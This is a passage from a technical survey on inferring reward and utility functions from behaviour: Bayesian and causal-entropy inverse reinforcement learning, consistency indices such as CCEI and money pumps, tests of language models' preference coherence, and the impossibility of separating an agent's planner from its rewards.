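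The path rule gives wrong predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose one action gives a sure reward of 1, and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation weights each action by the average of the exponentials of its possible rewards, which is about 2.7 for the sure action and 4.2 for the gamble. It therefore predicts the agent will gamble 61% of the time, although both actions have the same expected reward. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by applying the logit rule to expected future value at each step.

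### A probability for every reward function

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing the agent act. It assumes action-based logit choices and uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior after each choice.

In the two-state environment, suppose the observer knows that r₁ is 0 and thinks r₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Staying in state 2 is better than leaving by 0.5 if r₂ = 1 and worse by 0.5 if r₂ = −1. With a scaling factor of 2, the agent stays with probability 73% if r₂ = 1 and 27% if r₂ = −1. Seeing the agent stay once raises the observer's probability that r₂ = 1 from 50% to 73%, and seeing five stays raises it above 99%.

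If two reward functions imply the same choices, however, data never change their relative probabilities. The observer's answer then comes from the prior.

To report a single function, the observer can take the mean of the updated distribution, which minimises the expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for this mean also minimises the expected loss of value. The observer can instead report the most probable function. Ramachandran and Amir show that this is the function Ng and Russell's method returns if the observer knows the agent's full policy, that policy is optimal, and the prior is a Laplace distribution that favours rewards near zero.

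The posterior mean can imply behaviour that the agent never showed. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), give an example with five states in a row, where the agent always tries to move right, towards a large reward. The posterior mean overvalues the left end so much that the optimal policy in the leftmost state is to stay there. Choi and Kim therefore prefer the most probable reward function. But the mean goes wrong here because the logit model allows for mistakes, so it gives some probability to rewards under which moving right is a mistake. An observer who knows that the agent is optimal should exclude those rewards before averaging, but one who isn't sure has a reason to keep them.

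Computing the mean requires sampling many reward functions, and checking each one normally means finding its optimal policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this computation by sampling the values of actions instead. Each reward is then the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state.

### A comparison with known rewards

Choi and Kim also tested the methods on simulated agents whose true reward weights they knew. The agents moved on square grids where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Each region of a grid had its own reward weight, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each method received ten trajectories of 50 steps. The table gives averages over ten such data sets for a 24 × 24 grid with 144 regions. The value lost is how far the policy that is optimal for the learned weights falls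 short of the best policy, measured with the true weights.

| Method | Distance from true weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 1.26 | 16.32 |
| Maximum entropy | 11.98 | 0.60 |
| Bayesian mean, uniform prior | 5.67 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian mean, true prior | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Most probable function, true prior | 1.30 | 0.45 |

The margin method came closest to the true weights but produced by far the worst policy, while maximum entropy did nearly the opposite. The scale of the weights explains much of this difference. Multiplying all the weights by ten moves them far from their true values without changing the optimal policy, and the maximum-entropy method does not constrain its weights to the scale of the true ones.

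Despite its small distances, the margin method probably learned little beyond the fact that the weights were small. In five of the six settings that Choi and Kim tried, its distance was close to 0.1 times the square root of the number of weights. (In the sixth, with 36 weights, it was about 40% higher.) Guessing zero for every weight would have given about the same distance if the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, but the results fit a standard deviation much better.

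### The average of the feasible set

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers an observer who must act in a changed environment with no information beyond the agent's behaviour. An arbitrary reward function that fits this behaviour will work only by luck, and planning for the worst-case function can be too cautious and hard to compute. The paper recommends using the centroid, which is the average of all the reward functions that fit. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the policy that is optimal for the centroid has the highest average value across these functions.

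The feasible set is unbounded, so the observer has to average over a bounded part of it. Lazzati and Metelli show that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 favors some policies, which are optimal more often than others when we draw rewards at random from that range. They instead limit the values of states and the losses from wrong actions, in a way that gives every policy equal weight.

In the previous section's formula, a reward is V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − c(s, a), where c is the loss from taking action a. The values V are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The loss is always zero for the agent's action and has the same positive average for every other action. After rescaling, the average reward function, or centroid, therefore gives a reward of 1 for doing what the agent did and 0 for anything else. For an agent that follows the sequential logit rule, the centroid's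 reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it.

The observer can estimate these rewards from recordings alone, without knowing the transition probabilities, but learns very little from them about what the agent wanted. For the bird that flew from its nest to a field, the centroid gives a reward for flying from the nest, so its optimal policy is to keep trying however often a storm blows the bird back, even though a bird with a flight cost of 8 should have stayed in the nest. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reversed the effect of each arrow move on a grid. The policies based on these rewards tended to repeat the agent's original moves, which now led in the opposite direction.

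### Bus engines and the reward of one action

Economists study sequential logit choices under the name "dynamic discrete choice". In 1987, John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. The state was an engine's mileage, and the actions were to keep the engine or replace it. Running costs rose with mileage, and each action's reward included a shock that only Zurcher saw. Rust's method starts with a guess at the costs, solves for the best replacement policy, calculates how probable the recorded decisions are under that policy, and adjusts the guess.

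Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and maximum causal entropy are equivalent. With Gumbel shocks that average zero and a matching entropy bonus, the same rewards produce the same policy in both. Setting the noise scale to 1, the policy π satisfies

ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the reward r(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions. Rearranging gives

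r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Perfect knowledge of the policy determines only the first term. The observer can choose any V, and changing it is potential shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a result of this kind for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and showed that fixing the reward of one action in every state removes the ambiguity. Suppose that action has a reward of 0. The formula then becomes an equation for V:

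V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − ln π(a|s).

This has exactly one bounded solution, which determines all the other rewards. The table applies it to a logit agent in the two-state environment, with γ = 0.5 and true rewards of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The second column sets V to zero, and the third fixes the reward of staying at 0 in both states.

| | True | V set to zero | Staying fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
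| Reward for staying in state 1 | 0 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Reward for switching from 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.47 | 1 |
| Reward for staying in state 2 | 1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Reward for switching from 2 to 1 | 1 | −0.97 | −1 |
| Chance of choosing state 2 next, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Chance of choosing state 2 next, γ = 0.9 | 71% | 62% | 52% |

All three reward functions fit the observed behaviour perfectly. But if the agent becomes more patient, it will choose state 2 more often, while the reward function in the third column predicts that it will do so less often. The normalisation turned a lasting benefit of being in state 2 into a one-time reward for going there, and patience makes a one-time reward matter less relative to future rewards.

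Kang describes fixing one action's reward as a normalisation, not a restriction on preferences. This is true of behaviour in the observed environment, where some normalised reward function fits any logit policy, but counterfactual predictions under different discount factors or transition probabilities require the fixed reward to be correct. For engines, the observer may know the price of a replacement from invoices. In many other problems, no action has a known reward, and one is set to zero for convenience.

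The normalisation does no harm if the environment and discount factor stay the same, since potential shaping doesn't affect comparisons between policies. The observer can also predict the effect of a known subsidy for an action, because two rewards that differ by potential shaping still differ by the same shaping after the subsidy is added to both.

Other methods restrict the form of the rewards. If the observer knows that rewards in the two-state example depend only on the state, they can correctly infer from the logit policy that r₂ − r₁ = 1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from that of a simulated policy, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that the split is reliable only if rewards depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic and sufficiently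 connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that rewards change rarely over time or combine only a few features.

### Recovering rewards by classification and regression

Because the logarithm of the policy is already a fitting reward function, the observer can estimate the policy first and impose the normalisation afterwards. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), GenPQR, does this with standard tools. When one action in each state has a known reward g(s), it works as follows:

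1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, and take the logarithm of each predicted probability.
2. Treat ln π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward, and estimate the total from taking action a once and the known action from then on. The observer starts with a guess of zero, adds the discounted guess for the next state to each recorded reward, and fits a regression to the results. Repeating this brings the guesses closer to the true totals.
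3. For each action, subtract the known action's total from that action's total and add g(s). The result is the reward.

In the two-state example, with the reward for staying fixed at 0, the totals in state 1 are −1.95 for staying and −0.95 for switching. The reward for switching is therefore 1, as in the table.

The observer can also fix an average of the actions' rewards in each state instead of the reward for a single action. For example, suppose one set of hospital records shows which treatments doctors chose and another shows only how patients fared. The second set provides the average reward, which is missing from the first.

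*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, in simulations with 100 random seeds. DeepPQR relies on recordings of the known action for part of its calculation, while GenPQR learns from all actions. With 200 trajectories in which the known action was rare, the mean squared error in the rewards was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories in which the known action was common, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. In a separate test with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of outcome data reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21. The known action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they don't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

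Rare actions are a problem for all these methods because a small error in a tiny probability is a large error in its logarithm. Rare states are also a problem. In a simulated version of Rust's problem, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) finds that its method estimates rewards well for the low mileages that dominate the data but extrapolates poorly to high mileages.

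### How fast the estimates improve

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can fit all the weights at once with maximum causal entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The same rate applies to the gap between how well the fitted model and the best model in the class predict the agent's trajectories. Earlier guarantees for this gap gave a rate of only 1/√n. With the new rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many trajectories, rather than 100 times as many.

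The theorem assumes that no two sets of weights imply the same behaviour. The features must therefore be chosen to rule out potential shaping, as fixing one action's reward does. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, the estimates still converge at the fast rate, but to the weights that best predict the agent's behaviour in the observed environment. Those weights may be misleading in other environments.

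Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. In this case, maximum causal entropy also gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. When transitions are random, the two methods can give different answers on finite data. Maximum causal entropy remains a convex problem, comparatively easy to solve, but random variation in the recorded transitions adds to its error. Maximum likelihood may avoid that error, but its problem is generally not convex, so a search can get stuck at the wrong weights. Nobody has yet shown whether a single algorithm can be both fast and as accurate as the data allow.

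## Choices that no utility function fits exactly

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so one careless purchase among fifty can make an agent's whole record fail. An observer who still wants a utility function needs to know how far the choices are from fitting one and whether errors in the data could explain the gap.

Suppose an agent buys (2, 6) at prices (1, 1), spending 8, and (6, 1) at prices (2, 1), spending 13. At the first prices (6, 1) would have cost 7, and at the second (2, 6) would have cost 10. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so no increasing utility function fits both purchases.

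### The critical cost efficiency index

Afriat proposed a remedy in 1973. The observer picks a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. Setting e = 1 gives ordinary revealed preference, and lowering e removes comparisons. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

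In the example, the preference for (2, 6) over (6, 1) holds as long as 7 is at most 8e, or e is at least 0.875. The opposite preference holds as long as 10 is at most 13e, or e is at least about 0.769. Removing either comparison breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is the larger threshold, 0.875. For a longer record, the observer can find the index by binary search, running the GARP test at each value of e tried.

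The observer can still build a utility function from a modified version of the Afriat inequalities, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − e xₜ), which have a solution for any e below the CCEI. For e = 0.85, one solution gives the function

U(x, y) = min(5.25(x + y) − 35.7, 2x + y − 10).

This function gives (6, 1) a utility of 1.05 and (2, 6) a utility of 0, so the first purchase is the mistake under it. No bundle that cost less than 85% of what the agent spent has a higher utility than the one the agent bought.

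Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain the CCEI in terms of money. If it is 0.875, then under some continuous, increasing utility function, the agent could not have saved noticeably more than 12.5% of its spending on any occasion while reaching the same utility. Under every continuous, increasing utility function, the agent could have saved 12.5%, or as close to that as we like, on at least one occasion.

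### Money pumps

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how much a trader could earn from the agent's inconsistency. In the example, an imaginary trader buys (6, 1) for 7 at the first prices and (2, 6) for 10 at the second. The trader then sells each bundle to the agent for what the agent actually paid, 13 and 8. The profit is 4 out of the agent's total spending of 21, so the money-pump index is about 0.19. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with xₙ followed by x₁ again, the index is

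Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ.

The CCEI depends only on the comparison that is easiest to break, while the money-pump index adds up all the comparisons in the cycle. Suppose the agent had bought (5, 3) instead of (6, 1) on the second occasion, again for 13. That bundle would have cost exactly 8 on the first occasion. The choices still violate GARP, but any reduction in e puts (5, 3) outside the first budget and removes the violation, so the CCEI is 1. The money-pump index is 3/21, or 0.14. Echenique and colleagues also construct cycles of three purchases in which the CCEI is 1 and the money-pump index is arbitrarily close to 1.

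A longer record can contain many cycles, each with its own index. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2. The usual summary is the mean, which is 0.19 here. But 26 purchases have about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles, and Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the exact mean is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist. Researchers therefore often average over short cycles only. For example, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) uses cycles of two purchases.

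Kader instead samples cycles of every length. The method puts the purchases in a random order and forms a cycle from each unbroken stretch of that order by linking its last purchase back to its first. It also adds every pair of purchases that aren't adjacent in the order. For 26 purchases, each random order gives 625 cycles. Short cycles appear in more orders than long ones, so the method gives them less weight. On grocery data from 396 households, its estimates were close to the averages over cycles of at most four purchases, which suggests the shortcut did little harm there.

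Other indices differ in what the observer may change or ignore. The table applies five of them to the purchases of (2, 6) and (6, 1).

| Index | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Highest e, the same for all purchases, at which GARP holds | 0.875 |
| Varian | Highest average e, if e can differ between purchases | 0.94 |
| Houtman–Maks | Largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP | 0.5 |
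| Minimum cost | Smallest money value of the comparisons the observer must ignore, as a share of spending | 0.05 |
| Money pump | Trader's profit as a share of spending | 0.19 |

The first three indices equal 1 for consistent choices, and the last two equal 0. The CCEI is popular partly because it is easy to compute. Krishnamurthy notes that computing any of the Varian, Houtman–Maks and minimum cost indices is NP-hard.

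### Is the CCEI a degree of rationality?

Many empirical papers would interpret a CCEI of 0.875 to mean that the agent wasted 12.5% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means paying more than necessary to achieve something, and it is unclear what that something is when no utility function fits the choices. If the goal is to end up with the same two bundles, the agent could have bought each bundle at the prices it faced when it chose the other, for a total of 17 instead of 21. This saving of 19% is the money-pump index, which differs from the 12.5% implied by the CCEI.

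Polisson and Quah's wording avoids this problem, and Echenique recommends it. But their claim is about the worst single occasion, not total income. Under some utility functions that rank (6, 1) above (2, 6), the second purchase is fully efficient and the agent overspent by only slightly more than 1 on the first, which is about 5% of its total spending of 21.

Echenique also argues that a higher CCEI doesn't always mean a more rational agent. In one example, Alice and Bob each have the same two sets of preferences. Under the first, they spend 10% of their budget on the first good and 90% on the second, and under the other they do the reverse. Alice uses the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Prices alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and the budget is always 1. Both agents have a CCEI of 0.8, because a single period with the other preferences creates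 the same worst cycle as five do. The Houtman–Maks index is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, because dropping one of Alice's ten choices makes the rest consistent, while five of Bob's must be dropped.

The CCEI can even rise as preferences become less stable. In another of Echenique's examples, an agent spends its money on goods 1 and 2 in one period and on goods 3 and 4 in the next. Its CCEI is 0.43 if it splits its spending 60/40 in each period and 0.48 if the split is 90/10, even though the distance between the two periods' spending shares is larger with the 90/10 split. Echenique acknowledges that this distance is an arbitrary measure of instability, and since the agent switches to entirely different goods in both cases, it isn't obvious which case is less rational. The money-pump and Varian indices rank the two cases the same way the CCEI does. The comparison of Alice and Bob is more convincing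 because it depends only on how often each agent switches.

These examples matter most for studies that relate the CCEI to income or education. Even when the index ranks people correctly, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 and a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 may reflect very different changes in behaviour.

### Budgets that cross near the agent's choices

A score also depends on which budgets the agent faced. In the example, the budget lines cross at (5, 3), and an agent that picked a random point on each line would violate GARP only 14% of the time. The lowest possible CCEI for an agent that spends its whole budget is 0.8125, which results from buying (0, 8) and then (6.5, 0). A score of 0.875 is therefore in the bottom half of the possible range, even though it is close to 1.

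*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compares pairs of budgets to show what gives a test power, meaning a good chance of detecting an agent that doesn't maximise utility. If one budget line lies entirely inside the other, no choices can violate GARP. If the lines cross far from the bundles people choose, violations are possible but unlikely. The test has most power when the lines cross close to those bundles, because a small inconsistency is then enough to violate GARP.

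The standard measure of power, due to Stephen Bronars, is the share of random choosers that violate GARP. Andreoni and colleagues apply it to two earlier experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and another person. In the other, they chose between gambles, trading a larger prize against a better chance of winning.

| | Violated GARP | Average CCEI | CCEI below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
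| Dividing money: subjects | 9% | 0.998 | 2% |
| Dividing money: random choices | 75% | 0.88 | 59% |
| Gambles: subjects | 44% | 0.98 | 14% |
| Gambles: random choices | 91% | 0.82 | 80% |

Subjects were much more consistent than random choosers in both experiments. But researchers commonly treat any CCEI of at least 0.95 as close enough to rational, and 41% of random choosers would have passed that test when dividing money. Passing is weaker evidence of rationality when the test tolerates more inconsistency.

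Uniformly random choices are also an unrealistic alternative, because people's choices tend to cluster. Andreoni and colleagues therefore create artificial subjects by combining one person's choice from the first budget with another person's choice from the second. In one illustration, two real subjects are consistent, but a quarter of the artificial subjects violate GARP, compared with about 12% of uniformly random choosers. In another, with the same budgets but different choices, none of the artificial subjects violate it. This method can exaggerate how varied a person's choices would be, since someone who favours a good on one budget will probably favour it on the next. A refined version mixes choices mainly between subjects who chose similarly on the other budgets.

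In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) start from the hypothesis that the consumer chooses at random, and accept approximate utility maximisation only if the data reject that hypothesis. A set of budgets that does little to separate random choice from utility maximisation then makes it harder, rather than easier, to conclude that the consumer is rational.

### Choices measured with noise

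Sometimes the agent is consistent and the observer's records are wrong. Krishnamurthy gives a test for this case, in which the observer sees each bundle with a random error whose distribution is known. It adds an allowance T, measured in money, to every Afriat inequality:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) + T).

The test works as follows:

1. Find T*, the smallest allowance at which the inequalities have a solution.
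2. Simulate the measurement errors many times. Each time, compute the largest amount M by which they could have distorted any cost difference between two bundles.
3. If M reaches T* in fewer than, say, 5% of the simulations, conclude that the agent isn't maximising utility.

For a utility maximiser, an allowance of M is always enough to absorb the errors, so T* can't exceed M. The chance of wrongly rejecting such an agent is therefore at most 5%. Krishnamurthy also states the converse, that the agent must be a utility maximiser whenever T* is at most M. This is incorrect because errors can hide a real inconsistency, but the 5% guarantee doesn't depend on it.

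For the purchases of (2, 6) and (6, 1), the cost differences are −1 and −3, and T* is 1. Suppose the error in each quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then M is at least 1 about 42% of the time, so the errors could easily have produced the apparent cycle. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens less than 0.1% of the time, and the observer can reject utility maximisation.

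The test can still miss agents that don't maximise utility. An observer who controls the prices can choose them to reduce these misses. Krishnamurthy's method simulates agents that violate GARP and estimates how many the test misses after nudging all the prices at once in a random direction, and how many after nudging them in the opposite direction. It then moves the prices in the direction that gave fewer misses and repeats. The search finds prices that small changes can't improve, though very different prices might do better.

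Echenique and colleagues designed an earlier test for errors in recorded prices. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent on every occasion, so all the λs are equal. Then a consistent agent offers a trader no profit at the true prices, and any apparent profit must come from the errors. Krishnamurthy's test doesn't need this assumption. If the assumption is false because a household has more money in some months than in others, the earlier test may reject consistent households too often. The earlier test also uses an upper bound on the profit that errors could create, which tends to make it reject too rarely.

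### Inconsistency and the wrong formula

A particular formula for utility may fit an agent's choices poorly even if the agent is perfectly consistent. In *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) split the misfit into two parts. One part comes from inconsistency in the choices, and no utility function could remove it. The rest comes from misspecification, meaning that the formula is too restrictive.

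Halevy and colleagues use Varian's index, but the CCEI makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose the observer assumes U = a ln x + (1 − a) ln y, under which the agent should spend a fixed share a of its budget on the first good. The agent spent 25% on it the first time and 92% the second. With the best compromise, a = 0.64, the agent could have reached the same utility each time for 72% of what it spent, a total shortfall of 28 percentage points. No increasing utility function could have reduced the shortfall below 12.5 points, so about 15.5 points come from assuming this formula.

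An observer can use this split to decide what to do next. A more flexible formula should help if misspecification dominates, but a better formula can't remove inconsistency, so if that dominates, the observer needs a model of the agent's errors. In a 2014 version of the paper, Halevy and colleagues applied the method to data from an experiment by Choi and colleagues on choice under risk.

### How consistent people are

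In most budget experiments, many people violate GARP but few violate it severely. Andreoni and colleagues review several of these experiments. In one of the larger ones, Aurelio Mattei (2000) gave 20 budgets over eight goods, mostly school supplies, to 20 undergraduates, 100 graduate students and 320 readers of a consumer magazine. Fewer than 4% of each group had a CCEI below 0.95. Reinhard Sippel (1997) gave subjects ten budgets over eight goods that they had to consume during the session. Of these subjects, 57% violated GARP, but very few of the violations were severe. Harbaugh and colleagues offered children budgets of chips and juice boxes. Second graders were relatively inconsistent, while sixth graders did about as well as college students.

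Shoppers outside the laboratory violate GARP more often. Echenique and colleagues analysed two years of food purchases by 494 American households, recorded at supermarket checkouts between 1991 and 1993. They found violations in 396 households, but the typical money-pump index was only about 6%, or $12.80 out of average monthly food spending of $213. They could not reject the hypothesis that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations. Because their test rarely rejects, this is weak evidence that the households were consistent.

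The violations were more severe among poorer, older and less educated households. Choi and colleagues found some of the same patterns with the CCEI in a large field experiment. These patterns could mean that some groups make worse decisions. In the purchase data, they could also mean that some groups more often buy for several people with different tastes, or that their tastes changed more over the two years. A GARP test counts all of these as inconsistency.

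### Language models with a budget

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran budget tests on GPT-3.5 that covered decisions about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. Andrews reports that the average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But a model could have scored a perfect 1 by always spending half its budget on each of the two goods, since an agent with utility ln x + ln y would do the same.

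Later results are more mixed. Wen found in 2025 that assigning a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choices among lotteries, but fewer when the models reasoned more before answering. Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trader could exploit models' intransitive preferences with a money pump.

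A role can change a model's objective, so an observer should test consistency within one role at a time. If a model allocates a budget differently as a parent and as an investment adviser, pooling the answers could create cycles that neither role produces alone. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions for this reason. Wen's result still suggests that the score from a neutral prompt may not carry over to the roles in which people use a model.

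### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

A language model may give different answers when an observer repeats the same question. If it picks A over B in 84 out of 100 trials, no fixed utility function fits every answer, but a random-utility model can fit the frequencies. Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927. Each time the agent considers an option, its utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the agent picks the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing A over B is then

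P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The model resembles the logit choice rule, with normally distributed shocks in place of Gumbel ones.

If A, B and C all have variance 1/2, picking A over B 84% of the time implies a difference in means of 1, since Φ(1) = 0.84. If the agent also picks B over C 84% of the time, it should pick A over C about 98% of the time, since Φ(2) = 0.98. The observer can check this prediction against the agent's answers. With many options, the observer looks for the means and variances that make the recorded answers most probable. For 100 options there are 4,950 pairs but only 198 free parameters, after fixing the zero point and scale of utility, so a good fit is evidence of structure in the answers.

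The model implies that the agent picks A over B more than half the time exactly when μ_A is greater than μ_B. It therefore can't fit an agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, whatever the variances.

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes. An observer can add lotteries to the options and check whether each lottery's fitted utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely behaved as expected utility theory requires, and concluded that models develop increasingly coherent values as they grow. They also found that some of these values were undesirable. According to Andrews, stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues in 2026 still found substantial incoherence, so the strength of the original finding is disputed.

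Fitted utilities can be misleading when answers depend on how the observer words or arranges a question. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time under one wording and 20% under another. If the observer pools equal numbers of answers from each wording, the model picks A 55% of the time, and the fitted utilities show near-indifference, which is wrong for both wordings. Similarly, a model that always picks the first option listed will seem indifferent between all options if the observer varies the order. Thurstone's model treats these effects as random noise, although the observer could predict them from the prompt.

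Andrews suggests that testers write several descriptions of each formal choice problem and count contradictory choices across those descriptions as violations. This would penalise a model whose choices depend on irrelevant wording. The tester still has to decide which differences in wording are irrelevant, because rewording can also change the outcome described.

### Consistency as a training penalty

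Andrews proposes using these tests to train models as well as evaluate them. Training would penalise the model by 1 − CCEI after each batch of budgets. Andrews doesn't report a training run, so how well this works is unknown.

The CCEI suits this purpose because it changes smoothly with the model's answers. Suppose the agent that bought (2, 6) gradually shifts its second purchase along the budget line from (6, 1) towards (5, 3). Its CCEI rises steadily from 0.875 to 1, while its money-pump index falls from 0.19 to 0.14 and then jumps to 0 once the purchase moves past (5, 3). Such jumps make it harder for training to find small improvements. The CCEI can equal 1 when a tie hides a violation, but Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the trainer draws the prices independently at random from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget.

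Andrews also gives a stricter penalty for choices under uncertainty, based on a test by Echenique and Saito (2015). The model buys payouts for different events, such as rain and dry weather, and the test checks whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility function could explain all its purchases. Suppose it buys a payout of 3 for rain and 2 for dry weather when the rain payout costs twice as much per unit. Later it buys 10 for rain and 11 for dry weather when the dry payout costs twice as much. These purchases satisfy GARP but fail the test, because the model buys more of the expensive payout each time. The first purchase implies that, under the model's beliefs, rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, while the second implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

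A model can avoid both penalties and still have terrible goals. If a model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function U perfectly, then a second model that always makes the opposite choice fits −U perfectly, and a consistency test gives both the same score. This holds even if the first model always prefers the outcome in which more people survive and the second always prefers the one in which fewer do.

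## When it is unknown how the agent decides

The previous section ended with two models that always make opposite choices, so their choices fit U and −U. This assumes that each model picks what it prefers. The second model would make the same choices if its utility function were U and it always picked what it liked least.

Every method so far has assumed a link between utility and choice, such as perfect maximisation or the logit choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming one. They call the link a planner, a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

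### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if paired with a suitable planner, which maps reward functions to policies. Their proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is. For example, if an agent always eats a muffin when it could have cake or soup, a planner that always returns "eat the muffin" produces this behavior even from a reward function that values only soup.

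More data can't remove this ambiguity, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and everything about the environment. Watching the agent in new environments helps when the agent is optimal, but not here, because an unconstrained planner can match whatever the agent does in each of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations, which they call degenerate pairs.

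| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the muffin eater |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | It doesn't care what it eats |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It wants only to do what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It always does what it likes least |

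Lazzati and Metelli average the feasible set and obtain the same reward function as in the greedy pair. This function reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly but does not explain it.

A machine that acts for the agent without knowing its rewards can do very badly. Its regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy it follows. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst possible regret. This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Under R, the regret is the best value minus the policy's value. Under −R, it is the policy's value minus the worst value, both measured by R. The two regrets add up to the whole range from worst to best, so one of them must be at least half the range.

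For example, suppose the machine must serve a muffin or cake, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Always serving muffins could lose 2 compared with serving cake. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. These are worst-case losses, and an observer who thought some reward functions more likely than others could do better on average. But to learn those probabilities from behaviour, the observer needs to know how likely each planner is, which the observer can't learn from behaviour.

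### Preferring simple explanations

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

By this measure, the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any pair that fits the policy. One short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) turns any fitting pair into the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, which therefore can't be much more complex than it. If the policy's shortest program is a million bits long and each conversion takes 50 bits, the degenerate pairs are within 100 bits of the simplest fitting pair.

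If an agent that clumsily pursues R fits the behaviour, so does an agent that has the reward function −R and pursues the opposite of its reward function just as clumsily. The two explanations are about equally simple.

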